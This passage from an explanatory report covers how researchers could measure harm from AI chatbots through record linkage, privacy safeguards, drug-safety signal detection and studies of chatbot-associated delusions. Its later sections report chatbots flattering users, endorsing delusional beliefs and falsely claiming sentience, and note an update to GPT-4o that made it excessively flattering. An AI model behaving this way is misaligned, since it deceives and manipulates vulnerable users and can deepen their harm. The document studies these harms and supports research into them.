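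Morrin also suggests inviting people from this pool to take part in supervised experiments. These could compare chatbots that differ in how readily they agree with the user or in how they end a worrying conversation.

### When one organisation holds both records

A hospital that runs its own chatbot can store each conversation under the same patient number as the diagnosis, so it doesn't need to match separate sets of records. A hospital in China has already run a trial of this kind. However, a hospital records only what it treats. If a patient asks its chatbot about chest pain and later has a heart attack in another city, the heart attack will be missing from the hospital's records, and the patient will appear to have had no further problems.

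Employers can also link chats to their own records. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy for their staff, to job titles in a sample of 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. Some users had no usable job title, and the titles came from a single point in time, so a person who changed jobs during the study could appear under the wrong title.

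The researchers also joined usage to the financial accounts of US public companies. They matched 534 companies, but 50 had no financial year on file and another 67 had used the product only after their latest available accounts, which left 417. Almost any study of a new AI product will lose some cases for the second reason, because people start using the product months before the outcome records are available.

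Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues studied adoption, and their data would measure harm only coarsely. A fall in a company's profits can't be traced to particular AI answers. If the company replaced 50 people with AI, its records would show that they left, but not whether they found other work.

### Matching through a third party

When two organisations hold the records, a third party can join them and return only totals. OpenAI's economists and their co-authors used this arrangement, called a "data clean room", to compare how people with different jobs and levels of education use ChatGPT (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2025). The outside vendor described earlier joined the records for a sample drawn from about 130,000 users on consumer plans. The researchers reported no results for groups of fewer than 100 users.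 In OpenAI's recorded discussion *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said that the demographic information came from surveys and "other match data sets".

Some of OpenAI's other research uses simpler links. *Work at the Frontier* takes each person's occupation from the role they gave when they signed up for a ChatGPT Business account, and drops anyone who gave none. *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* infers a user's industry from the domain of their work email address, so it would put a hospital's surgeons and accountants in the same group.

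These links all describe who the users are, but a clean room could just as easily hold dated records of what happened to them later. For the chest-pain study, the AI company would send a third party a scrambled identifier for each user, the date of the conversation and the kind of advice given. Hospitals would send scrambled identifiers, arrival times and diagnoses. The third party would match the two files and return a table of counts. If it applied the 100-user minimum to every cell, it would have to withhold the count of 60 late arrivals in the earlier example.

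The company's rules determine whose conversations its dataset includes. For one dataset of 1.8 million conversations, OpenAI left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted content. Researchers studying harm to teenagers would therefore need another source of data.

### Medical records that users connect themselves

In the US, users of ChatGPT Health, a feature of ChatGPT, can connect their own medical records so that the chatbot can explain a test result or help them prepare for an appointment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*, users authorise access within ChatGPT, and a company called b.well supplies the connection. b.well's network covers more than 2.2 million healthcare providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources. At launch, OpenAI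 did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

The records can include discharge summaries, clinical notes and test results. If a user keeps their records connected, the same account could contain a question about chest pain from Monday and a heart attack diagnosis from Tuesday. For a consumer chatbot, this is the most direct way to link the two.

However, users connect their records to get more useful answers, and a study of whether those answers harmed them would need separate permission. People who connect their records may also be sicker than other users, or more trusting of technology companies. The connection can also change the advice they receive, because a chatbot with access to a history of heart disease may answer differently. A low rate of harm among these users would therefore be weak evidence about the many people who ask ChatGPT the same question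 without connecting their records.

### How to match two files

Unless the records already share an account or patient number, someone has to decide which ones belong to the same person. The simplest method is *exact matching*. The two organisations first put an identifier they both hold, such as an email address, into the same form, for example all lower case. Each then hashes the address with the same secret key. The same address always produces the same string, so a third party can pair the strings without seeing the addresses.

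Exact matching fails when identifiers differ at all, even by a missing dot in an email address. If someone gave ChatGPT a personal email address and the hospital a work one, their records won't match. If a couple shares an address, one partner's conversations may match the other's hospital records. Government agencies can use national identity numbers, but chatbots don't normally ask for those.

*Probabilistic matching* combines several weaker clues. For each one, analysts estimate two probabilities: *m*, the chance that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and *u*, the chance that they agree if they belong to different people. Each clue then adds a match weight:

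weight if the records agree = log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)

weight if they disagree = log₂[(1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*)]

Every extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. Here are some invented but plausible values:

| Clue | *m* | *u* | Weight if they agree | Weight if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00004 | +14.6 | −5.6 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
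| First name | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.5 | −3.3 |
| Billing postcode | 0.85 | 0.0005 | +10.7 | −2.7 |

A chatbot account in the name of Kate Morgan and a hospital record for Katherine Morgan agree on everything except the first name, so their points total 14.6 + 9.9 + 10.7 − 3.3 = 31.9. If the hospital has a million patients and Kate is one of them, the odds that any particular record is hers start at about one to a million, or −20 points. Adding this to the total gives about 12 points, or odds of about 4,000 to 1 that the account and the record belong to the same person.

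If Kate has moved house, the postcodes disagree and the total falls to 18.5, so the chance that the records are hers is only about one in four. If she uses a free account with no billing postcode, the total is 21.2 and the odds that they are hers are only slightly better than 2 to 1. A matched sample may therefore contain too many paying customers and too few people who have recently moved.

Adding the weights also assumes that the clues are independent, which they often aren't within a family. Kate's twin sister, living at the same address, would score 31.9 as well.

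Analysts usually accept pairs that score above one threshold, reject those that score below another, and check the rest by hand. Higher thresholds produce fewer false links but miss more true ones.

### What false and missed links do to the result

A false link gives a user some stranger's outcome. Suppose that bad advice doubles the risk of a hospital admission from 1% to 2%, and that 10% of links are false. The strangers never received the advice, so their risk is 1%. The measured risk among people who received it would be:

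0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 1% = 1.9%

The study would then report that bad advice multiplies the risk by 1.9 instead of 2. More generally, if *f* is the share of false links and *R* is the true risk ratio:

measured risk ratio = 1 + (1 − *f*)(*R* − 1)

Even if half the links were false, the study would still find a ratio of 1.5. Random false links therefore weaken a real effect but don't create one. False links can create an apparent effect if they aren't random, for instance if frequent patients have more entries in the hospital's files and so more chances to be matched to the wrong person. Chatbot users would then appear sicker than they are.

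Missed links can do more damage, because researchers may assume that anyone without a linked hospital record stayed well. If the true risk of admission is 2% among people who received bad advice and 1% in a comparison group, matching that misses 30% of admissions in both groups lowers the measured risks to 1.4% and 0.7%. The ratio is still 2, but the measured number of extra admissions drops from 10 to 7 per 1,000 people. If the comparison group comes straight from the hospital's own files, it needs no matching, so its measured risk stays at 1% and the ratio falls to 1.4. If the matching missed half the admissions among people who received bad advice and none in the comparison group, both measured risks would be 1% and the effect would disappear.

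The comparison group may also contain people who used AI without the researchers' knowledge. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues counted 11,784 public companies as non-adopters because they couldn't match them to a ChatGPT Enterprise account. They removed known customers of OpenAI's other products, but some of the remaining companies may buy AI from its competitors, which the researchers warn could make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are. In the chest-pain study, if 20% of the comparison group had received equally bad advice from another chatbot, that group's risk would be 1.2% instead of 1%, and the measured risk ratio would be 1.67 instead of 2. Researchers could roughly estimate the correction needed by asking a small random sample of the comparison group which chatbots they use.

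## Keeping personal data private and what that costs the analysis

Matching a chat account to a hospital record joins facts that a person has kept apart. Suppose a woman has told a chatbot how much she drinks, using an email address that doesn't contain her name. Her hospital has her name and the date of a fall. Joining the two records connects her name to her drinking, and an insurer or employer who saw the result could hold it against her. Researchers can reduce this danger by hiding data, making it less precise or deleting it, but each method takes away something the analysis needs.

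### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a hospital treats 200,000 patients a year and releases only each one's age, sex and date of admission. With 80 ages, two sexes and 365 dates, there are 58,400 combinations, so an average of three or four patients share each one. Adding a diagnosis from a list of 100 raises the number of combinations to 5.84 million. If patients were spread evenly across them, about 97% would have a combination no one else shared. If the file were linked to chatbot logs, a neighbour who saw the ambulance and heard about the heart attack could then find the patient's row and read what he had asked the chatbot.

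The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, makes the same point in general terms: the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. The draft treats data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to another source about them, or infer something specific about them from it. Chat logs prepared for matching with hospital records have to fail the linkage test, because the study depends on linking each person's records across the two sources.

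Conversations are especially hard to anonymise because people describe their lives in them. "I'm the only vet on the island and my wife has just left me" contains no name but could still identify the speaker. OpenAI has released a model called Privacy Filter that masks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers, but not occupations or family events. On a standard test it found 98% of the details it was meant to find. If it did equally well on chats and its misses were independent, a conversation with 20 such details would still have a one in three chance of keeping at least one. OpenAI describes the filter as "not an anonymization tool". Masking can also remove information researchers need, such as the date on which a user's chest pain began.

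Replacing an email address with a scrambled code doesn't necessarily make the data anonymous either. In the EDPB's view, a code still identifies someone if its holder can use it to tell that person apart from others and treat them differently. Whether data count as anonymous also depends on who holds them. An independent institute that receives hospital excerpts and has no realistic way to identify the patients may hold anonymous data, but a vendor that analyses the same excerpts on the hospital's instructions holds personal data, because the hospital can identify the patients. Like the vendor, most "data clean rooms" that work for an AI company would presumably hold personal data.

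### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health information in a special category that organisations may use only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research. It also limits organisations to using personal data for purposes compatible with the one for which they collected it, but presumes that scientific research is compatible.

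Much therefore depends on what counts as research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), also a draft, lists six signs of it: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, an aim of adding to public knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. Companies' studies can qualify. The draft's example of one that does not is a retailer studying its customers to plan its marketing and keeping the results to itself. An AI company that linked chats to outcomes only to tune its product would closely resemble that retailer. It would have a much better case if it let outside researchers publish whatever they found.

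Even if a study qualifies as research, the company still needs a legal basis and an exception for health data. If it first collected the chats by consent, it may need to ask for consent again, and it can't require users to agree to unrelated research in order to use the chatbot. The EDPB advises against relying on consent when illness severely affects a person's capacity to give it. This would rule out consent for many people in acute psychosis, so researchers studying chatbots and psychosis might have to wait until patients recovered or rely on a national law that permits the study.

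In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation collecting data from people must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the identifiers will be scrambled so that the recipient can't identify anyone. According to the EDPB's account, the court judged whether this duty applied from the collecting organisation's point of view. An AI company that plans to send coded records to a clean room would therefore have to tell users when it collects their data.

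### The gap in US law

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the firms that work for them, but generally not consumer chatbots. In The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, warns that medical records lose HIPAA's protection when people connect them to ChatGPT Health. Geoghegan argues that OpenAI is then bound only by its own promises, and that it can change its terms. OpenAI says it stores health conversations separately, with extra encryption, and doesn't use them to train its foundation models.

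This gap does little to help independent researchers. HIPAA still covers the hospital's own copy of the records, so outside researchers who want to link it to chats face the full set of rules. An AI company that already holds both the chats and the connected records faces far fewer. It could therefore run the study most easily, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

### Retention periods and slow harms

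Privacy law encourages companies to delete data early, and many users prefer that too. OpenAI removes most deleted chats within 30 days and keeps "temporary" chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for no longer than that. If the company had already de-identified a deleted chat, researchers could still analyse it, but they couldn't link it to what happened to the user.

Deleting chats early has little effect on a study of heart attacks that occur within a week, but it removes most of the evidence from a study of harms that take years to appear. Suppose bad advice leads to harm after a varying delay, with half of the cases appearing in the first year, half of the rest in the second, and so on. If doctors identify 200 cases and ask for the conversations, a company that deletes chats after 30 days will still have about 11 of them, compared with about 100 if it kept chats for a year.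 The 11 would also be the cases where harm appeared fastest, which may differ from the rest.

A short log can also mislead researchers about timing. The man who developed delusions in March began his nightly conversations in January, but a 30-day log would make them appear to have begun in February. Researchers would also miss a gradual change over many months, because they would have no earlier messages to compare with the latest ones.

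One compromise is to classify each conversation soon after it happens, keep the date, model version and type of advice under a coded identifier, and delete the text. Researchers could then link the short record to a diagnosis three years later. But they couldn't correct the classifier's mistakes or look for a harm nobody had thought of when the company chose the categories. The short record would also still be personal health data.

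European law can allow such a store. The EDPB accepts that organisations may keep data longer for research, provided they name at least an area of research, not just "future research", and regularly review whether they still need the data. Researchers may refuse a request for erasure only if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. It would be hard to argue that losing the data of one person in 100,000 does that, even though deletions could bias the results if people who regretted a conversation were more likely to request them.

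### What each technical protection loses

*Aggregate-only output*, which Anthropic Insights and clean rooms use, prevents analysts from inspecting a doubtful match or reading an unusual case that would explain the others. They can adjust for age or earlier illness only if someone built that adjustment into the query.

Totals can also reveal facts about individuals. If one query finds seven heart attacks among 140 users in a town, and another finds six among the 139 who are under 90, the one remaining user had a heart attack. A *minimum group size* of 100 wouldn't prevent this, because both groups exceed it. Such a minimum does stop anyone from publishing a table about a handful of people, but it also hides rare harms. Of the 100,000 people who asked about chest pain, 60 arrived late. If an analyst split those 60 by two model versions and four age groups, the eight cells would average 7.5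 cases, and a rule that withheld every count below 10 could remove most of the table. Results for people in small towns or with rare diseases would be the first to be withheld.

A *secure research environment* limits the analysis less. Approved researchers work remotely on individual records under coded identifiers, so they can check links and adjust for confounding in the usual way, but they can take away only aggregate results. The EDPB describes one for school data, in which researchers submit a detailed plan, sign confidentiality agreements and need ethical approval to see anything about pupils' health. However, work in these environments is slower, fewer people can check it, and the researchers still see sensitive records. That exposure matters more for chat transcripts, which may contain names, than for a table of diagnoses.

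*Computation on encrypted identifiers* protects the matching step. In one common method, the AI company and the hospital each turn their email addresses into numbers by the same rule. The company raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, the hospital raises its own to a secret power *b*, and they exchange lists and repeat the step on each other's. Because

(*x*^*a*)^*b* = (*x*^*b*)^*a*

a person on both lists ends up with the same final number, and in practice the arithmetic is of a kind that nobody can easily reverse. If both sides shuffle the lists, they learn how many people match without learning who. More elaborate versions can add up outcomes for the matched group. But probabilistic matching becomes much harder, and no human can look at a borderline pair. The method also does nothing to protect the final count, which may still expose someone if it is small.

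*Differential privacy* protects the count itself by adding random noise to it. The guarantee concerns two versions of the data that differ only in whether one person is included. For any result the analyst might see,

probability with the person included ≤ e^ε × probability without them

and the same holds with the two swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strictness, and lower values give more privacy. The usual method for a count draws the noise from what statisticians call a Laplace distribution. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε.

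Suppose the true number of serious cases rises from 6 in one quarter to 12 in the next.

| Epsilon | Most that one person can multiply the probability of a result | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the published figures show a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14.1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The noise hides the doubling at an epsilon of 0.1, but hardly matters at 1, because chance already causes more variation than the noise does. Counts this small would vary from quarter to quarter even if the underlying risk stayed the same. Chance alone gives the difference between the two quarters a standard deviation of about 4.2. Adding the noise raises it to about 4.7 at an epsilon of 1 and to over 20 at 0.1.

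The noise stays the same size however large the count, so it wouldn't obscure a rise from 6,000 cases to 12,000, but it can obscure changes in rare harms or small groups. If analysts count conversations, and one person may contribute up to 20, the noise has to be 20 times as large to give the same protection, so it makes sense to count people instead. Publishing repeatedly also requires more noise, because each release reveals a little more. A team that allowed itself a total epsilon of 1 for a year and published a count every month would have an epsilon of one twelfth for each count, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 17. Regular monitoring, which helps catch new harms early, is therefore harder to protect than a single study.

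Stronger encryption could make a company's chat logs unreadable to researchers. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even the company can't read them, and to use automated systems to detect safety problems. If it does, researchers would depend on whatever those systems record and on chats that users donate.

### Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

The protections above assume that companies tell users honestly who sees their conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, used leaked documents to reveal that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

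Reviewers also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes includes what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. Extra attributes like these make a record unique. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that humans may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after publication. The page lists improving OpenAI's models among the reasons staff and service providers may read chats, unless the user has opted out. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who turn the setting on.

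Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) explains that the project's reviewers look for faults such as condescension, flattery and too many emojis, and flag only obvious factual errors. Separate safety teams look for threats of harm or self-harm. The project therefore had little to do with finding harm, and it reduced the privacy of users' conversations without showing what happened to the users afterwards.

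Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

### Surveillance or uncounted harm

Opponents of linkage can point out that these users objected to strangers reading their chats even without a medical record attached. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain hasn't agreed to let anyone track whether they go to hospital. A linked database could also outlast its original purpose. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its customers' data became part of the sale. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would handle police requests for health data, a serious matter for women who ask about reproductive health. People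 who fear such uses may stop asking about their health or leave out important symptoms. *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen, 2026) adds discrimination to the possible risks of uploading health records.

Part of the case for using the data comes from *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, the same organisation as Crawford. Nicholas argues that without information on how people use AI, policymakers can't tell which feared harms are occurring. For example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions after researchers found that chatbots gave false information about US elections. Nobody outside the company could judge whether this protected voters or just made it harder for them to inform themselves. Nicholas was writing only about usage data, but the argument applies to outcomes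 too.

Nicholas favours donated data and published statistics over giving researchers direct access to the logs, and doubts that clean rooms and differential privacy can always reduce the risks enough to justify that access. But relying on donors can shrink the sample. In the Pennsylvania search study, only 15% of the patients approached ended up in the analysis.

The objection that linking records amounts to surveillance is strongest against a permanent database that joins everyone's chats to their medical records. It is much weaker against a single study in which researchers first tell users, let them refuse and fix the research question, then publish a small table of results and destroy the links. Such a study would still intrude on some people who never read the notice, but forbidding it would leave some harm uncounted, including deaths at home that followed a chatbot's advice.

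## Finding unexpected harms with the methods of drug safety

Researchers have to choose a linked study's question before they join the records, so the study can't find a harm that nobody has thought of. Someone had to notice that a few heavy chatbot users were developing delusions before anyone could design a study of it. Drug regulators have worked on detecting unexpected harms for decades. They collect reports of suspected harm, screen them for unusual patterns, check those patterns against medical records and decide whether to act. They call such a pattern a *signal*, which suggests a possible harm worth investigating but doesn't prove that the drug caused it.

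### From a report to a warning

Suppose a woman faints a week after starting a new tablet. She or her doctor can report this to the regulator without showing that the tablet caused it. This system is called *spontaneous reporting*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about 6 million such reports a year in seven databases, which covered products from vaccines to animal food. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), designed to publish reports in real time instead of every quarter. For drugs, the FDA codes each event with a standard medical dictionary called MedDRA, so that reports from different people use the same terms.

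Patients and doctors report voluntarily, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells AI services to drug companies, collects the FDA's warnings about the data. A report doesn't establish that the drug caused the event, and nobody can calculate a rate of harm from reports, because most events never reach the database. *The Adverse Drug Reactions from Patient Reports in Social Media Project* cites an estimate that, on average, people report no more than 5% of serious reactions. At 5%, 40 reports would represent 800 cases, but the percentage varies by drug and year, so multiplying the number of reports by 20 doesn't reliably estimate the number of cases.

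Reports also depend on someone suspecting the drug. In *active surveillance*, the regulator looks for the outcome in medical records whether or not anyone blamed a medicine. The FDA started its Sentinel Initiative for this purpose in 2008, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Will crowd-sourced online search data become a better 'sentinel' for adverse event reporting?* Analysts can also use prescription records to count how many people took the drug, which they can't do with spontaneous reports. If 50,000 people took it and 100 of them fainted, analysts can compare that rate with the rate among people taking something else for the same illness.

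A signal may lead to a warning, a restriction on who can have the drug, or no action. In April 2024, the FDA required a group of cell therapies to carry its most prominent kind of warning, about a type of blood cancer, after reports produced a signal. In July 2023, it began investigating whether GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, led to suicidal thoughts. IntuitionLabs reports that an analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 patients did not confirm that signal.

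### Screening reports for a signal

With millions of reports, analysts need a way to decide which to read first. *Disproportionality analysis* tests whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than on others. Imagine a public database of chatbot reports with these invented totals:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
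| All other chatbots | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = (40 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 4% ÷ 1% = 4.0

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds, so each count of delusions is divided by the other reports on the same row:

ROR = (40 ÷ 960) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,900) ≈ 4.1

The two measures are close when the harm is a small share of all reports. Analysts also need to rule out chance. *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose*, which applied the ROR to cholesterol drugs, counted a signal when there were at least three cases and the 95% confidence interval had a lower end above 1. Chatbot A's interval runs from about 2.8 to 6.0, so it would pass easily.

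A PRR of 4 doesn't mean four times the risk, because the calculation leaves out the number of users. Suppose chatbot A has 100 million users and the others have 10 million between them. A's users then file 0.4 delusion reports per million people, while the others' users file 10 per million, which is 25 times as many. A still has the higher PRR because its users file so few reports about anything else.

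The ratio can also fall when the harm hasn't changed. If chatbot A's owner retires a popular voice and 3,000 users file complaints, the 40 delusion reports become 1% of 4,000 reports and the PRR drops to 1.0. A reporting system for chatbots would need to separate complaints about the product from reports of injury.

### How news coverage creates a false signal

Suppose instead that chatbot A is no worse than its rivals. Delusions make up 10 of its 1,000 reports and 100 of the other chatbots' 10,000, so the PRR is 1.0. A newspaper then runs a story about a man who lost his job after months of conversation with chatbot A. Thirty readers recognise what happened to someone in their family and file reports, some about events a year old. Chatbot A now has 40 delusion reports out of 1,030, for a PRR of 3.9 and an ROR of 4.0. These invented figures are almost identical to those in the example of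 a real problem.

The number of reports about a medicine can change sharply over time. Reports on Definity, a contrast agent for ultrasound scans, rose from 134 in 2004 to 624 in 2007, fell to 9 in 2011 after the FDA had added a warning, and were above 500 again in 2022. IntuitionLabs attributes this pattern partly to publicity, but changes in how many patients received the drug could also have contributed.

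This problem is especially likely with chatbots because journalists, lawyers and officials tend to name one product. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI alleging harms that included delusions and suicide. The lawsuits gave people who already blamed ChatGPT for a relative's illness a new reason to report it, much more than they gave people whose relatives had used a less famous chatbot.

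Analysts can check for the effect of publicity by comparing the date of each event with the date of its report. If a news story produced the signal, many of the new reports should describe old events, and the signal should be absent from reports filed before the story appeared. This comparison works only if the form asks for both dates and people remember them.

### Finding a drug interaction in search logs

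People often look up a symptom without reporting it to anyone. *Web-Scale Pharmacovigilance* (White, Tatonetti and colleagues, 2013) tested whether those searches could reveal a harm before doctors knew of it. A fair test required a real harm that nobody had yet published when people made the searches.

In an earlier study, *Detecting drug interactions from adverse-event reports*, Tatonetti, Denny and colleagues (2011) found a strong signal in the FDA's reports that taking paroxetine, an antidepressant, with pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, raised blood sugar. They then examined medical records at three sites. Patients who took both drugs had an average rise of 19 milligrams per decilitre, and neither drug had that effect alone.

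White and colleagues used search logs from 2010, the year before that result came out, so news of the interaction couldn't have prompted anyone's searches. The logs came from 6 million people who had agreed to share them, and contained 82 million queries about drugs, symptoms and illnesses. Among people who had searched for both drugs and people who had searched for only one, the researchers counted how many had also searched for any of about 80 terms connected with high blood sugar, such as "blurry vision". About 10% of the people who looked up both drugs had searched for at least one of these terms, compared with 4% to 5% of those who looked up only one drug.

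This gap could also appear without an interaction, because people who take two medicines are often sicker than people who take one and may look up more symptoms of every kind. To see whether the method could separate real interactions from this effect, the researchers also tried it on drug pairs known to raise blood sugar and on pairs with no known link to it. It distinguished the two groups fairly well.

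A search for a drug doesn't prove that the person took it, and a search for "blurry vision" is much weaker evidence of illness than a blood test. The result is still persuasive because the FDA reports, the medical records and the searches agreed, even though each has different faults. Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich (2013), in *Postmarket Drug Surveillance Without Trial Costs*, found that people are more likely to report sudden reactions that start soon after taking a drug, while searches are better at picking up milder ones that start later. Searches could therefore help detect chatbot harms that build up over months.

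An AI company could try the same method on its own logs, with advice in place of a drug. For example, it could find users whom its chatbot had encouraged to stop a medicine, and count how many asked about dizziness or insomnia in the month before that conversation and in the month after. Comparing each user with themselves would remove the effect of differences between users in age, long-term illness and general worry about health. The company wouldn't need outside records.

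But a chatbot can influence users' later questions, which a search engine in 2010 couldn't do for an unpublished drug interaction. If the chatbot mentions that stopping the medicine can cause dizziness, users may ask about dizziness because they have just read about it. People also tend to ask about stopping a medicine when they already feel unwell. A rise in questions about dizziness would therefore only be a reason to look at medical records.

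### Screening psychiatric notes in Denmark

The closest thing so far to active surveillance of chatbots is a study of psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region. Sidse Olsen, Christian Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched 10.7 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings of "ChatGPT", which they got by asking ChatGPT, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*.

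The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. The researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Other patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

Staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbot use, so the risk of harm among users is unknown. Dividing 38 by all 53,974 patients gives 7 in 10,000, but many of them may never have used a chatbot. A UK survey in October 2025 found that more than a third of adults had used one for mental health support. Use was probably lower in Denmark during the earlier years of the study. But if a third of the Danish patients had used one, that would be about 18,000 people, and the notes mention chatbots for only 126.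 Dividing 38 by 126 doesn't give the risk either, because a nurse is more likely to record a patient's chatbot use when it seems to be causing trouble.

The number of notes describing possible harm grew over the period. Østergaard thinks that greater awareness among staff explains part of the increase and that many more cases went unrecorded. Both are plausible, but the notes alone don't show how much of the increase came from more harm rather than closer attention to it. Aarhus University states that the study doesn't establish a direct causal link.

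The study's entry in an incident database omits that caution. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) classifies the study as an incident because chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The OECD's monitor uses AI to generate such summaries. An analyst who counted the monitor's entries would therefore treat the study as one confirmed harm, when it contains 38 unconfirmed ones. A drug regulator would keep the individual cases and record how strong the evidence was for each.

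### 185 reports from users and families

Reports from the public can cover people who never see a psychiatrist. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots harmed them or someone close to them, began collecting such reports through a web form in August 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed those submitted up to early February 2026. Removing duplicates and reports with too little detail left 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

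Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each of the 185 reports. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had apparently endorsed the person's beliefs. Social isolation appeared in 57% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four reports described a death by suicide.

These percentages describe people who found a support group's website and filled in its form, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause delusions. Morrin and colleagues present them only as early signal detection. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records or chat logs. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the reports, but without knowing how many people use each chatbot, we can't tell whether its popularity alone explains that figure.

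The raters often disagreed about whether delusions were present. They gave the same answer for 71% of reports, and their kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Brief accounts written after the event often don't describe how firmly the person held a belief. A better form would help. The form for relatives had a question about whether the person had become isolated, but none about whether the chatbot had endorsed a false belief, so the raters could find that only if someone happened to mention it.

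Of the 86 reports that gave a date for the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, had made it excessively flattering. That month, ChatGPT also became able to draw on a user's past conversations. Morrin and colleagues note the overlap but add that growing use might explain the peak.

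The timing of the form could also explain the peak. It opened in August 2025, when people harmed that June would have remembered it clearly and might still have been looking for help, so they had more reason to report than people harmed in 2023. People whose trouble began in January 2026 had only weeks to recognise it and respond. If the form had opened in August 2026, the peak might well have been in mid-2026. OpenAI could test the GPT-4o explanation far better by checking whether signs of delusion in its logs rose within days of the update and fell after the company withdrew it.

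### Chat logs from 19 people

Those reports rely on people's memories of their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the actual logs, shared by 19 people who reported psychological harm or by their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might write, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message.

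The model marked delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and false claims of sentience in 21.2% of chatbot messages. More than 70% of chatbot messages contained some form of flattery or excessive agreement. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express romantic interest.

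Moore and colleagues checked how the model had coded 560 messages and found that it matched the human majority on 78% of them. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts towards others.

The study has no comparison group. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 users had the outcome. Flattery appeared in 70% of messages, but chatbots might flatter users without delusions just as often. Applying the same codes to logs from people who used the same model for just as long and stayed well would show which behaviours were more common before a delusion. It would not show whether the behaviour or the person's illness came first. The researchers also could not determine which model nine of the 19 people had used.

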